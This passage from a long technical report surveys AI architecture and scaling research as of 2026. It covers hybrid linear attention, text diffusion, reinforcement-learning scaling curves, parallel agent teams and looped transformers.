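Other results suggest how much attention a hybrid needs. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) varied the proportion of attention layers in small models and found that it had little effect on general language modelling but a large effect on recall. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) fitted scaling laws to several mixtures. The hybrids had lower loss than pure attention throughout, and one attention layer in eight was enough at high compute budgets. A developer who looked only at loss might therefore use too little attention for good recall.

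MiniMax (2025), another Chinese developer, described such a mistake in the same week that *Kimi Linear* appeared. Its earlier model MiniMax-Text-01 combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a simpler linear form without the correcting step. The hybrid looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time, but at larger scale it proved clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires connecting several facts from different places. The team devised tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but couldn't tell whether the tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model. It went back to full attention for M2.

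MiniMax's other reasons were practical. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, and the software for reusing earlier parts of a conversation was immature. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but the company couldn't yet achieve that in a commercial service. It expected linear attention to become more worthwhile as texts got longer. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, Scholak (2025), who works on hybrids himself, objected to readers who took the post to mean that efficient attention had no future.

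In 2026 MiniMax switched to sparse attention for its M3 model rather than returning to linear attention. Sparse attention keeps the growing store but reads only selected parts of it. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports the company's claim that this makes generation 15.6 times as fast at a million tokens.

### What the strongest open models use

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the best evidence that hybrids work in very large models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and 69 of its 93 layers use KDA. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) explains that K3.1 Pro, released that November, kept those layers and switched the other 24 from full to sparse attention. K3's quality shows that a hybrid can compete at this size, but nobody has trained a full-attention K3 to show what Moonshot gained or lost by choosing a hybrid.

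Other leading developers have made similar choices. Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 model uses full attention in 15 of its 60 layers, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). Raschka's tally of open models in *Attention mechanism distribution* lists 15 that use this kind of linear attention and 7 with Mamba-like layers, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3. But 27, including Xiaomi's trillion-parameter MiMo-V2.5-Pro, keep ordinary attention and restrict some layers to nearby text. The leading closed models may use any of these designs, since their developers don't publish the details.

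Whether the transformer is already being replaced depends partly on what counts as a transformer. Mixture-of-experts models are transformers by any ordinary definition, because they change how much of the network runs but not how attention works. They divide each layer's feed-forward part, which processes every token separately after attention, into many "experts", and a small router sends each token to a few of them. K3, for example, uses 104 billion parameters per token, under 4 per cent of its total.

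It is harder to judge whether hybrids count as a replacement for the transformer. Most of K3's layers can't look up an individual earlier token, but the model relies on the minority that can. K3 therefore doesn't prove that pure transformers still lead or that recurrent networks have beaten attention. A leading model with no attention at all would settle the question, but none of the large open models described here comes close.

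It's unclear whether text diffusion models would count as a replacement, because most use a transformer but don't write from left to right. During training, the program hides a random share of the tokens and the network predicts them from the text on both sides. To write, the network starts with blanks and fills in several at a time over repeated passes. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model published in February 2025, came close to Meta's Llama 3 of the same size on several tests, and Google demonstrated Gemini Diffusion that May.

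Filling 1,000 blanks in 50 passes can be much faster than writing 1,000 tokens one by one, but it makes the text somewhat less coherent. Suppose "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally good answers. A model that chooses both words at once, independently of each other, will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Later passes can fix this if the method lets the model revise its choices, but each extra pass reduces the speed advantage. The model also can't simply reuse its stored keys and values, because they depend on later words that may still change.

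### How much past progress came from new designs

A replacement would matter most if it improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that earlier improvement in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. When they removed well-known refinements from small transformers one at a time, they found that most had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

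They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading recurrent networks before 2017, in models of up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extended the two curves to a typical large training run of 2023 and estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla balance of data and parameters reduced it by a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted by about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the total.

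The direction of this result is more convincing than the exact figure. A run of that size uses about 100,000 times the compute that their largest models would take at Chinchilla's ratio, so a small error in either slope could change the figure greatly. The LSTM was a standard design of its time, so the result doesn't apply to Mamba or KDA. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000 estimate, put the transformer's advantage at a factor of seven, or about 20 per cent of the gains on the same scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite a factor of 60 from the same work, which would make it about 41 per cent.

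Changes within the transformer era look modest by comparison. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author combined public model recipes with public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on each combination. Better data was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and better model recipes to using 3.7 times as much. They add that much work on models was meant to keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

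So far, the hybrids' efficiency gains have been closer in size to those from these refinements than to the jump of 2017. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's claim that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, but that figure also includes gains from a sparser mixture of experts and better data. The gains on long inputs are larger, and may matter more now that models write long chains of thought and work through long tasks.

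### Why a better design might not win

If the best designs pull ahead only at large scale, as Gundlach's result suggests, a potential successor could look mediocre, or even worse than the transformer, in every experiment a university can afford. A large laboratory could afford the test, but it would be risking a very expensive run on a design with no track record.

The new design also has to suit existing chips, which have a slow connection to memory. MiniMax found that many linear designs spend so much time fetching data that much of the chip sits idle, even during training. Transformers benefit from years of work on software that avoids this problem, and chip makers design new hardware around the models their customers already run. A rival with a better scaling law could still lose to a transformer that does three times as much useful work on the same chips.

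Rohan Anil, a former leader of pretraining for Google's Gemini, starts from this constraint. He and Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, founded Core Automation to develop a design that keeps learning after release. 机器之心 reports in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) that Anil sees no practical value in a design that is better in theory but runs badly on hardware, and that the company has put its architecture and systems engineers on one team. The founders don't insist on abandoning the transformer altogether.

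Developers can reduce the risk by converting a model they have already trained. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) treats conversion as a problem of choosing which layers should keep full attention. There are about 53 trillion ways to choose 15 layers out of 60, too many to test. When MiniMax tried a related conversion, limiting some of M2's attention to nearby text, performance fell as inputs got longer. The team concluded that the parts of the network that retrieve distant information had formed early in pretraining and hardly adapted later.

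Researchers may also be neglecting alternatives. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million English-language computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the field's attention was spread across them. The coefficient is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. The field's coefficient was flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. AI's share of the papers grew from 40 to over 55 per cent.

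Lu and colleagues also counted ideas, treating each noun as one idea. A noun became established when it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and no longer counted as in use after three years below that threshold. New nouns multiplied after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, and again after the transformer. Both times, the number in use later fell below the level a fitted growth curve predicted, and the fall was steeper after the transformer. Lu and colleagues conclude that a bigger breakthrough leaves less variety for the next one to draw on.

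The growing concentration is well documented, but the evidence for the conclusion about ideas is much weaker. "Attention" was a common word in computer science long before 2017, so the study's method wouldn't have counted the transformer's central operation as a new idea. Lu and colleagues say that too few years have passed since 2022 for a definite claim about language models. Their finding that 54 per cent of researchers' moves between fields ended in AI is less striking than it sounds, because they used only three fields. Moves into AI could have made up nearly half of the total even if as many researchers had left AI as joined it. The study covers published papers, but much of the work on new designs now takes place inside companies. KDA and Gated DeltaNet spread through open models while the field was supposedly converging, although both mostly build on the transformer rather than break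 with it.

AI systems could search for designs that researchers overlook. In 2021, David So and colleagues at Google had a program alter the code of a transformer, train the variants and keep the best. The resulting model, Primer, reduced the compute needed for training by as much as a factor of four at 500 million parameters, and most of the gain came from two simple changes. In 2025, a team in China let language models propose, program and test linear-attention designs. After 1,773 experiments, the team reported 106 designs that beat existing ones. It compared the result to AlphaGo's victory at Go, but the models were small and the improvements were modest.

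An automated search for new architectures depends on small experiments, which also limit what it can find. A program that ranks designs by how well tiny models perform will tend to select refinements that help at every size, and it could easily discard something like the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. Comparing how quickly each design improves as compute increases would work better, but that takes several training runs per design, and the largest must be big enough to show the difference.

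## How far can longer reasoning and reinforcement learning carry current models?

Developers can also improve a pretrained transformer without changing its design or making it larger, by training it to reason with reinforcement learning and by letting it compute for longer on each question. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, combined the two methods, and OpenAI charted the effect of each on its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33 to 66 per cent, and a hundredfold increase in answer-time computation raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent. Scores on one test cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the charts do not show how far the same methods can go on harder problems.

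### One round of training

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematical problems with known answers. In a typical round, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt. If an attempt went on too long, the software inserted a sentence saying that time was up. A program then compared each final answer with the correct one.

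Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The training program makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these differences. The adjusted model then produces the next attempts. The program doesn't measure which steps in an attempt were useful. But over thousands of problems, a useful step such as checking a result should appear more often in right attempts than in wrong ones, so training should make it more common.

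If all 16 attempts get the same score, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will fail all 16 about 85 per cent of the time, and one that solves it once in 1,000 will do so about 98 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on problems that the model already solves occasionally.

### Where the gains level off

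Khatri's team spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) comparing ways of doing this. They found that the share of new problems solved, R, follows an S-shaped curve as training compute, C, increases:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of runs, B was about 2 for the team's best recipe, ScaleRL. With that B, a model has made 80 per cent of its gain at twice C_mid and 99 per cent at ten times C_mid, so another tenfold increase in compute adds almost nothing. Pretraining does not level off in this way, at least until the loss nears its floor.

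The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the next 50,000 followed the forecast closely. But the ceiling applies only to one model, one set of problems and one recipe. With an earlier recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer reasoning also raised the ceiling, though progress was slower at first. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, had a much higher ceiling and overtook the small model using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. A laboratory that reaches the ceiling can therefore raise it with a better base model, which makes pretraining more valuable.

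The ceiling is hard to predict. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both an S-curve and a straight line (on a logarithmic scale) to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and the two often fitted equally well. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. Meta has reported straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model, but this doesn't rule out a ceiling, because the middle of an S-curve also looks straight.

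### More computation on each question

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training teams of agents, distinguishes three ways to use more computation to answer a question. A model can write a longer chain of thought, which the paper traces to work by Snell and colleagues in 2024. It can write many separate answers and have a program or another model pick one. Several copies of the model can also run in parallel and share results as they work.

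A longer chain of reasoning gives a model room to check its work and correct mistakes, but it only helps if the model keeps finding useful things to do. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 101 agents worked on a machine-learning task for 12 hours. Their average score barely rose in the second half, from 52.0 to 52.7.

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 5 per cent, 16 attempts give a 56 per cent chance and 100 give more than 99 per cent. But most tests contain questions of very different difficulty. The model needs 693 attempts for an even chance of solving a question that it gets right once in 1,000 attempts, and 6,931 for one that it gets right once in 10,000. If each further group of questions needs ten times as many attempts as the last, the score will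 rise roughly with the logarithm of computation, as it does in many measured curves.

Making many attempts at a problem helps only if there is a way to identify the right answer among them. Without an automatic check, the simplest method is to take the most common answer, but this can reduce accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 5 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, more attempts make this method more likely to choose the wrong answer.

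### Do more agents solve harder problems?

In September 2026, OpenAI said that about 10,000 agents working in parallel had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The run took 88 hours. If parallel agents can do the work of a large research institute, a company could make more discoveries simply by adding chips.

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in October that this expectation is mistaken. He thinks adding agents gets work done sooner but does much less to make harder problems solvable. If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents. If the power is 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many. He thinks the clearest evidence on large teams shows even weaker returns, with each tenfold increase in team size adding no more points than the one before. By contrast, he notes, Alan Chan and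 colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling effective research labour would make AI software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

One of Naam's figures comes from OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Experiments therefore grew roughly as tokens to the power of 0.1. This is weak evidence about the agents themselves, because experiments also need chips, and researchers may use tokens to design better experiments rather than run more of them.

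Direct tests of teams mostly agree with him about diminishing returns. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the gain came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents were far ahead of ten or thirty after two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer. *Agensh* (2026) gave teams running GPT-5.6 Sol six hours to reproduce complex software:

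| Agents | Tests passed, average of five tasks | Tests passed, pandoc (a document converter) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | |
| 32 | 26.5% | |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | | 55.1% |

*Agensh* presents the number of agents as a new dimension for scaling. On pandoc, each doubling of the team added an average of 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points from there to 1,024. The gains hadn't stopped at 1,024 agents, but every team had the same six hours, so the largest team had over a thousand times as much total working time as one agent.

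Teamwork compares less favourably when total agent-hours are equal. In the 12-hour experiment, pairs of agents that shared their work for six hours scored 57.4 on average, well above a single agent working for 12 hours. But the better of two agents that never communicated scored 57.6, so the benefit came from having a second attempt. With 120 agent-hours, enough for ten pairs or 20 separate agents, the best pair scored 75.5, against an expected 71.4 for the best separate agent. The pair figure comes from only ten team runs, though, and a different statistical estimate reverses the order.

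Whether a team of AI agents does better than a single agent depends heavily on the structure of the task. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 experiments with a fixed token budget. Teams did 81 per cent better than one agent on financial analysis, which splits into separate questions about sales, costs and markets, but 39 to 70 per cent worse on planning in the game Minecraft, where every action changes what the player can do next. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents* reports that one agent usually matched or beat a team with the same compute on reasoning questions, except when the text was badly corrupted. Both studies used models that are now old, and developers have since begun training agents to work together.

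*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents wrote better programs than a single agent, at a much higher cost, and that they helped most on easy tasks. Newer models therefore still show the pattern that matters most for Naam's argument.

Even so, these results don't show that research by many agents would level off in the same way. A score out of 100 has to flatten, and the tests a program still fails near the end are probably the hardest. Toby Ord instead estimated how speed grows with the number of agents, using the economists' assumption that N workers work at a rate proportional to N^λ. He puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol, similar to human teams. A hundred agents would then work as fast as 10 to 25 perfectly coordinated ones, and 10,000 as fast as 100 to 630. This is compatible with Naam's claim that agents mainly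 save time, but saving time on AI research matters because it may bring a more capable model sooner.

Noam Brown, who leads much of OpenAI's work on multi-agent systems, also gives most of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result to the underlying model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said. He added that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that OpenAI hadn't tested this because of the expense. The main contrary evidence is a September paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, in which a team of agents finished one task that a single agent never completed despite having plenty of time. The newsletter Understanding AI doubts whether that result extends much beyond a few examples.

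### Who pays for the thinking?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated that matching the gain from 100 times as much answer-time computation takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The estimate comes mainly from OpenAI's o1 charts, where each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds about half as many points as a tenfold increase in answer-time computation. The same gain therefore takes about four tenfold increases instead of two. Later OpenAI models gave broadly similar results.

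The estimate is sensitive to small errors in reading the charts. Epoch AI's figures, 33 points for a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning and 60 for a hundredfold increase in answer length, imply about 4,000 instead of 10,000. Epoch AI objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that there are few data points. It also expects better methods to have improved the returns since o1, and notes that the score rose more than twice as steeply with ScaleRL as with an older recipe. The estimate is good evidence that early reinforcement learning gave poor returns compared with longer answers, but a weak basis for forecasting the returns in 2030.

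Ord's larger concern is that companies pay for training once and for reasoning every time someone uses the model. Spread over a billion answers, an extra $100 million of training adds 10 cents to each. Using a hundred times as much computation for an answer that used to cost one cent adds 99 cents to every answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't avoid this problem, because it improves results largely by teaching models to use longer answers well.

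Epoch AI agrees with that last point but doubts the burden will last. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. At Epoch's estimated rates, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

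Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones can be brittle and tend to look best on benchmarks, so the cost of real work may fall more slowly than benchmarks suggest. Both sides could be right about different users. A laboratory trying to prove a new theorem must pay the initial price, while an office that can wait two years may pay very little.

### New abilities or old ones?

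If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to do what it could already do, the base model's abilities limit how far the training can go. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this was true of current methods. Their trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had only a few attempts at a problem, but fewer when each had many. The base models also already produced the kind of reasoning that the trained models used.

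A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model has a 40 per cent chance of solving each question in one half of a test and a 2 per cent chance in the other half. It averages 21 per cent on one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts it solves almost every question. Training might raise its success rate to 95 per cent on the first half and reduce it to zero on the second. The trained model then averages 47.5 per cent on one attempt, but it can't exceed 50 per cent however many attempts it gets.

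Cheng and colleagues found that training could narrow or widen the range of problems a model solved. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. On AIME 2024, it did better than the base model with one attempt per problem but solved fewer problems with 1,024. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, the score rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024.

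A model can solve more puzzles in 1,024 attempts without having learned anything new. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing only how often a model uses strategies it already has can produce either result. When they compared 16 attempts by each model at the same questions, about 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the base model's attempts. Those methods may not be new, because a method that the base model used 3 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 attempts about 61 per cent of the time.

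Other researchers report that training can go further. Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for 16,000 GPU-hours in 2025 and reported that it discovered new strategies. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training with a curriculum, which usually progresses from easier to harder problems. That could help with problems on which all 16 attempts would otherwise fail. Wen and colleagues showed that the comparison can change if a right answer counts only when the reasoning is sound, because a model that tries 1,024 times may sometimes be right by luck.

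The distinction between new and old abilities matters less for long tasks than it seems. Because errors compound, a model that can do every step may still almost never finish the whole task, and training that only makes each step more reliable can make it finish much more often. Epoch AI says that reinforcement learning has in practice let models do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of answer-time computation. Yue's result is a bigger concern for research that depends on rare ideas, because training that makes ordinary answers more reliable may eliminate the unusual one that solves the problem.

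### Beyond mathematics and code

Both methods need a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and it must be very accurate when good answers are rare. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a grader wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the failures. Only about 9 per cent of the accepted answers will be right, so training on them will mostly reinforce mistakes, and selecting one of them will usually give a wrong answer. If the grader wrongly accepted only one failure in a million, about 99.9 per cent of the accepted answers would be right. A proof checker can be that accurate, but people can't when they judge a business plan or a legal argument.

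Developers might not need a grader for every field if skills learned in mathematics carried over to other fields. Maggie Huan and colleagues found in 2025 that they sometimes do, and that reinforcement learning preserves a model's other abilities better than training on worked examples. Cheng and colleagues found less consistent results when they trained Qwen and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematical problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better while the other got worse. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming, but the benefit didn't extend to every other kind of task.

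Those are small models, and the leading laboratories have since applied reinforcement learning to many more kinds of work. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* says this huge effort doesn't yet appear to have produced much improvement outside tasks with easily checked results. Even within software engineering, it says, models often show worse judgement than an intern. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement. Software engineering is still a useful case, because a program can check whether code passes its tests far more easily than whether the design will still make sense a year later.

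## Can running a model repeatedly replace making it larger?

People use the term "recursive inference" for two different methods. A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a token. A recursive language model is an ordinary model that calls itself, through a program, on parts of a long task. Both use extra computation where a developer might otherwise use a larger model. Looping requires changing the network and usually its training, while recursive calls work with a trained model as it is.

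### Looping through the same layers

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, an early looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers. Two opening layers turn each token into a list of 5,280 numbers. The model also creates a second list for each token, called the state, and fills it with random numbers. Four middle layers take both lists as input and produce a new state, then repeat the process with the new state and the original list for as many loops as the user chooses. Two closing layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token. With 32 loops, every token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. A single pass through a fixed stack of layers can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence, and looping adds steps without adding parameters.

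Running a model's layers repeatedly, instead of adding more layers, saves memory but not computation. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced two Ouro models, the larger of which has 2.6 billion parameters in 48 layers and runs all the layers four times. Each token therefore takes about as much computation as it would in an ordinary model with 4 × 2.6 = 10.4 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, Ouro's parameters take up 5.2 gigabytes, while the ordinary model's would take up 20.8.

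Looping saves memory only on the parameters. Attention also stores keys and values for earlier text, and each loop produces its own set. At 16 bits per number, Ouro's four sets take about 1.6 megabytes per token, so a text of 32,000 tokens needs about 50 gigabytes, ten times as much as the parameters. Zhu and colleagues found that the smaller Ouro model could keep only the last loop's set while writing its answer. Its score barely fell on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and dropped two points on the harder MATH-500. But it still needed all four sets while reading the prompt.

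Looping doesn't make answers faster either, because each loop can't start until the previous one finishes. Four loops through 48 layers take about as long as one pass through 192. Ouro can reduce this time with a small additional network, called a gate, that estimates after each loop whether another would help. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a gated model using an average of 2.5 loops scored about 66 per cent, against 67 per cent with all four loops.

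### Better reasoning, but no more knowledge

Geiping's team trained Huginn on 800 billion tokens, a large share of them code and mathematics. On GSM8K it solved none of the problems with one loop and up to 42 per cent with 32 loops. The team also trained the same network on 180 billion tokens without looping. After the same number of tokens, Huginn solved 10 per cent of the problems and the network without looping solved 2 per cent. The two had the same number of parameters and the same data, but Huginn used far more computation. Its training took nearly as much computation per token as that of an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show that looping was the best use of that computation.

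Ouro is a stronger test because Zhu and colleagues trained it on 7.7 trillion tokens. The 2.6-billion-parameter base model beat Alibaba's Qwen3-8B by 80.5 to 77.7 on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, and by 90.9 to 62.3 on MATH-500. It was slightly behind on MMLU, at 74.6 to 76.6. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so by the usual approximation Ouro took less than a third as much compute to train. However, the last stages of Ouro's training included a lot of mathematics and many questions with worked answers, which may explain much of the gap on MATH-500. After further training in reasoning, Ouro solved 50 per cent of the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 67 per cent for Qwen3-8B.

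Zhu and colleagues tested what looping itself contributes by training small models to memorise invented biographies. Looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of information per parameter. At that rate, a model with 2.6 billion parameters can hold about 650 megabytes of facts, however many times it loops, while one with 10.4 billion can hold four times as much.

Looping helped a lot when the task was to combine a few known rules. In one experiment, models had to work out nested arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, without writing out intermediate steps. A three-layer model got 11 per cent right in one pass and 92 per cent when it ran its layers four times. An ordinary 12-layer model, which used the same amount of computation but had four times as many layers to store, got 35 per cent. Having to reuse the same layers apparently helped the model learn a procedure it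 could repeat.

Looping also helps small models trained on ordinary web text more with mathematics than with everyday knowledge. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* reports on a 12-layer model with about 200 million parameters that could run each layer up to three times. Looping improved its mathematics score by 22 per cent but barely affected its everyday knowledge. The looped model also did 6.4 per cent better at mathematics than a 36-layer model that used the same amount of computation. Looping could therefore provide some of a larger model's reasoning ability, but a system that relied on it would need to look up many of its facts. Adding a relevant fact to the question raised Huginn's score on a science quiz from 38 to 49 per cent.

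### How much is a loop worth?

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small models with one, two, four or eight loops and fitted a scaling law to the results. In their law, a looped model has the same loss as an ordinary model trained on the same data with this many parameters:

N_eff = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

N_once counts the parameters that the model uses once per token, N_rec counts those in the loop, and r is the number of loops. The exponent φ would be 1 if running a layer four times were as good as having four different layers, and 0 if the extra loops were useless. Its measured value was 0.46, so four loops make each looped parameter worth about 1.9 parameters (4^0.46). For example, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops performed as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with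 a billion.

If the same law held for Ouro, its 2.6 billion parameters would be equivalent to about 4.9 billion, but it would need as much computation as a model with 10.4 billion. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest run Schwethelm and colleagues used to check their results had less than a thousandth of Ouro's training compute. φ also depends on the model's design. It rose to 0.65 when they gave the model two parallel channels for carrying information between loops. It fell to 0.38 when they saved computation by letting only the later loops contribute to the training corrections, a common shortcut that Huginn also used. The law describes loss, which may understate the benefit for reasoning, but their models were too small to show consistent differences on reasoning tests.

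*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, Meta, September 2026) found that the benefit of adding loops levels off. The paper fitted several formulas to models with up to eight loops and used them to predict the loss at 16. A formula in which the benefit approaches a ceiling had less than a third of the error of one like Schwethelm's, in which the benefit keeps growing. The ceiling is higher for mixture-of-experts models, because the router can send a token to different experts on each loop, including ones that the token hasn't used yet.

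Chen and colleagues then trained a looped model and an ordinary one with just over twice as many parameters, using the same compute for each, about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Both were mixture-of-experts models.

| | Looped model, 5 loops | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.3 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Computation per token when answering | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 31.8 | 29.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 41.2 | 42.9 |
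| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 27.0 | 39.8 |
| Average of 14 tests | 46.9 | 50.2 |

The smaller model did about as well as the larger one on reasoning but much worse on knowledge, and it needed 80 per cent more computation per token. Looping is therefore most attractive when memory is scarce. For a fixed training budget of 5 × 10^21 FLOP, the best choice under Chen and colleagues' law is two loops if the parameters must fit in 3 gigabytes, and no looping if they can take up 10 gigabytes.

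This also explains why some studies find that looping helps and others find that it hurts. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) notes that looped models have lower loss than ordinary ones with the same parameters and data, but higher loss when both have the same depth and the best split between model size and data. It also notes that no looping method has yet been shown to improve the scaling exponent, which sets how quickly loss falls with scale. On this evidence, looping lets a model do more with a given amount of memory, but the gain is one-off and doesn't make loss fall faster with further scaling.

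### Training a looped model

Training through many loops can easily go wrong, because each loop amplifies small errors from the last. In Geiping's first large run, the network ended up with the same state for every token in a passage. In the second, it learned to ignore the state, so 32 loops were no better than one. The third run worked, after the team changed how the layers rescale their numbers and cut the learning rate. Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight loops, but the loss kept jumping, so they reduced the number to four.

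Users can't improve a model simply by adding loops after training. The larger Ouro reasoning model scored 76 per cent on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, with the four loops it was trained for, but 39 per cent with eight. Reinforcement learning, which has greatly improved ordinary models, didn't improve Ouro either. One reason was that the software used to generate attempts quickly is designed for models that use the same number of layers for every token. But training with a fixed four loops also didn't help, perhaps because the models were small and had already been trained on millions of worked examples.

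A company with a good ordinary model would rather convert it into a looped one than train a new model. The cheapest way is to run some of its middle layers repeatedly, without retraining. One 2026 paper reported that this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's MMLU-Pro score by 2.6 points. *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* (2026) reports that when the Lithuanian company Digisensus tried this on two larger Qwen3.8 models in October 2026, no setting improved accuracy by more than chance could explain.

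Conversion with retraining looks more promising. The Chinese developer Z.ai has used it for GLM-5.4, its first flagship model with loops, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Z.ai trained its GLM-5 base model further and made it run 28 of its layers twice. The company says that the loops helped most in mathematics, science and long texts, and that on some tests the model wrote 10 to 14 per cent fewer reasoning tokens. These are Z.ai's own tests, and part of any gain may come from the additional training. Z.ai evidently sees looping as an addition to scaling rather than a substitute, since it says its next model will be much larger, with both more parameters and greater depth of computation.

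### Tiny models that solve puzzles

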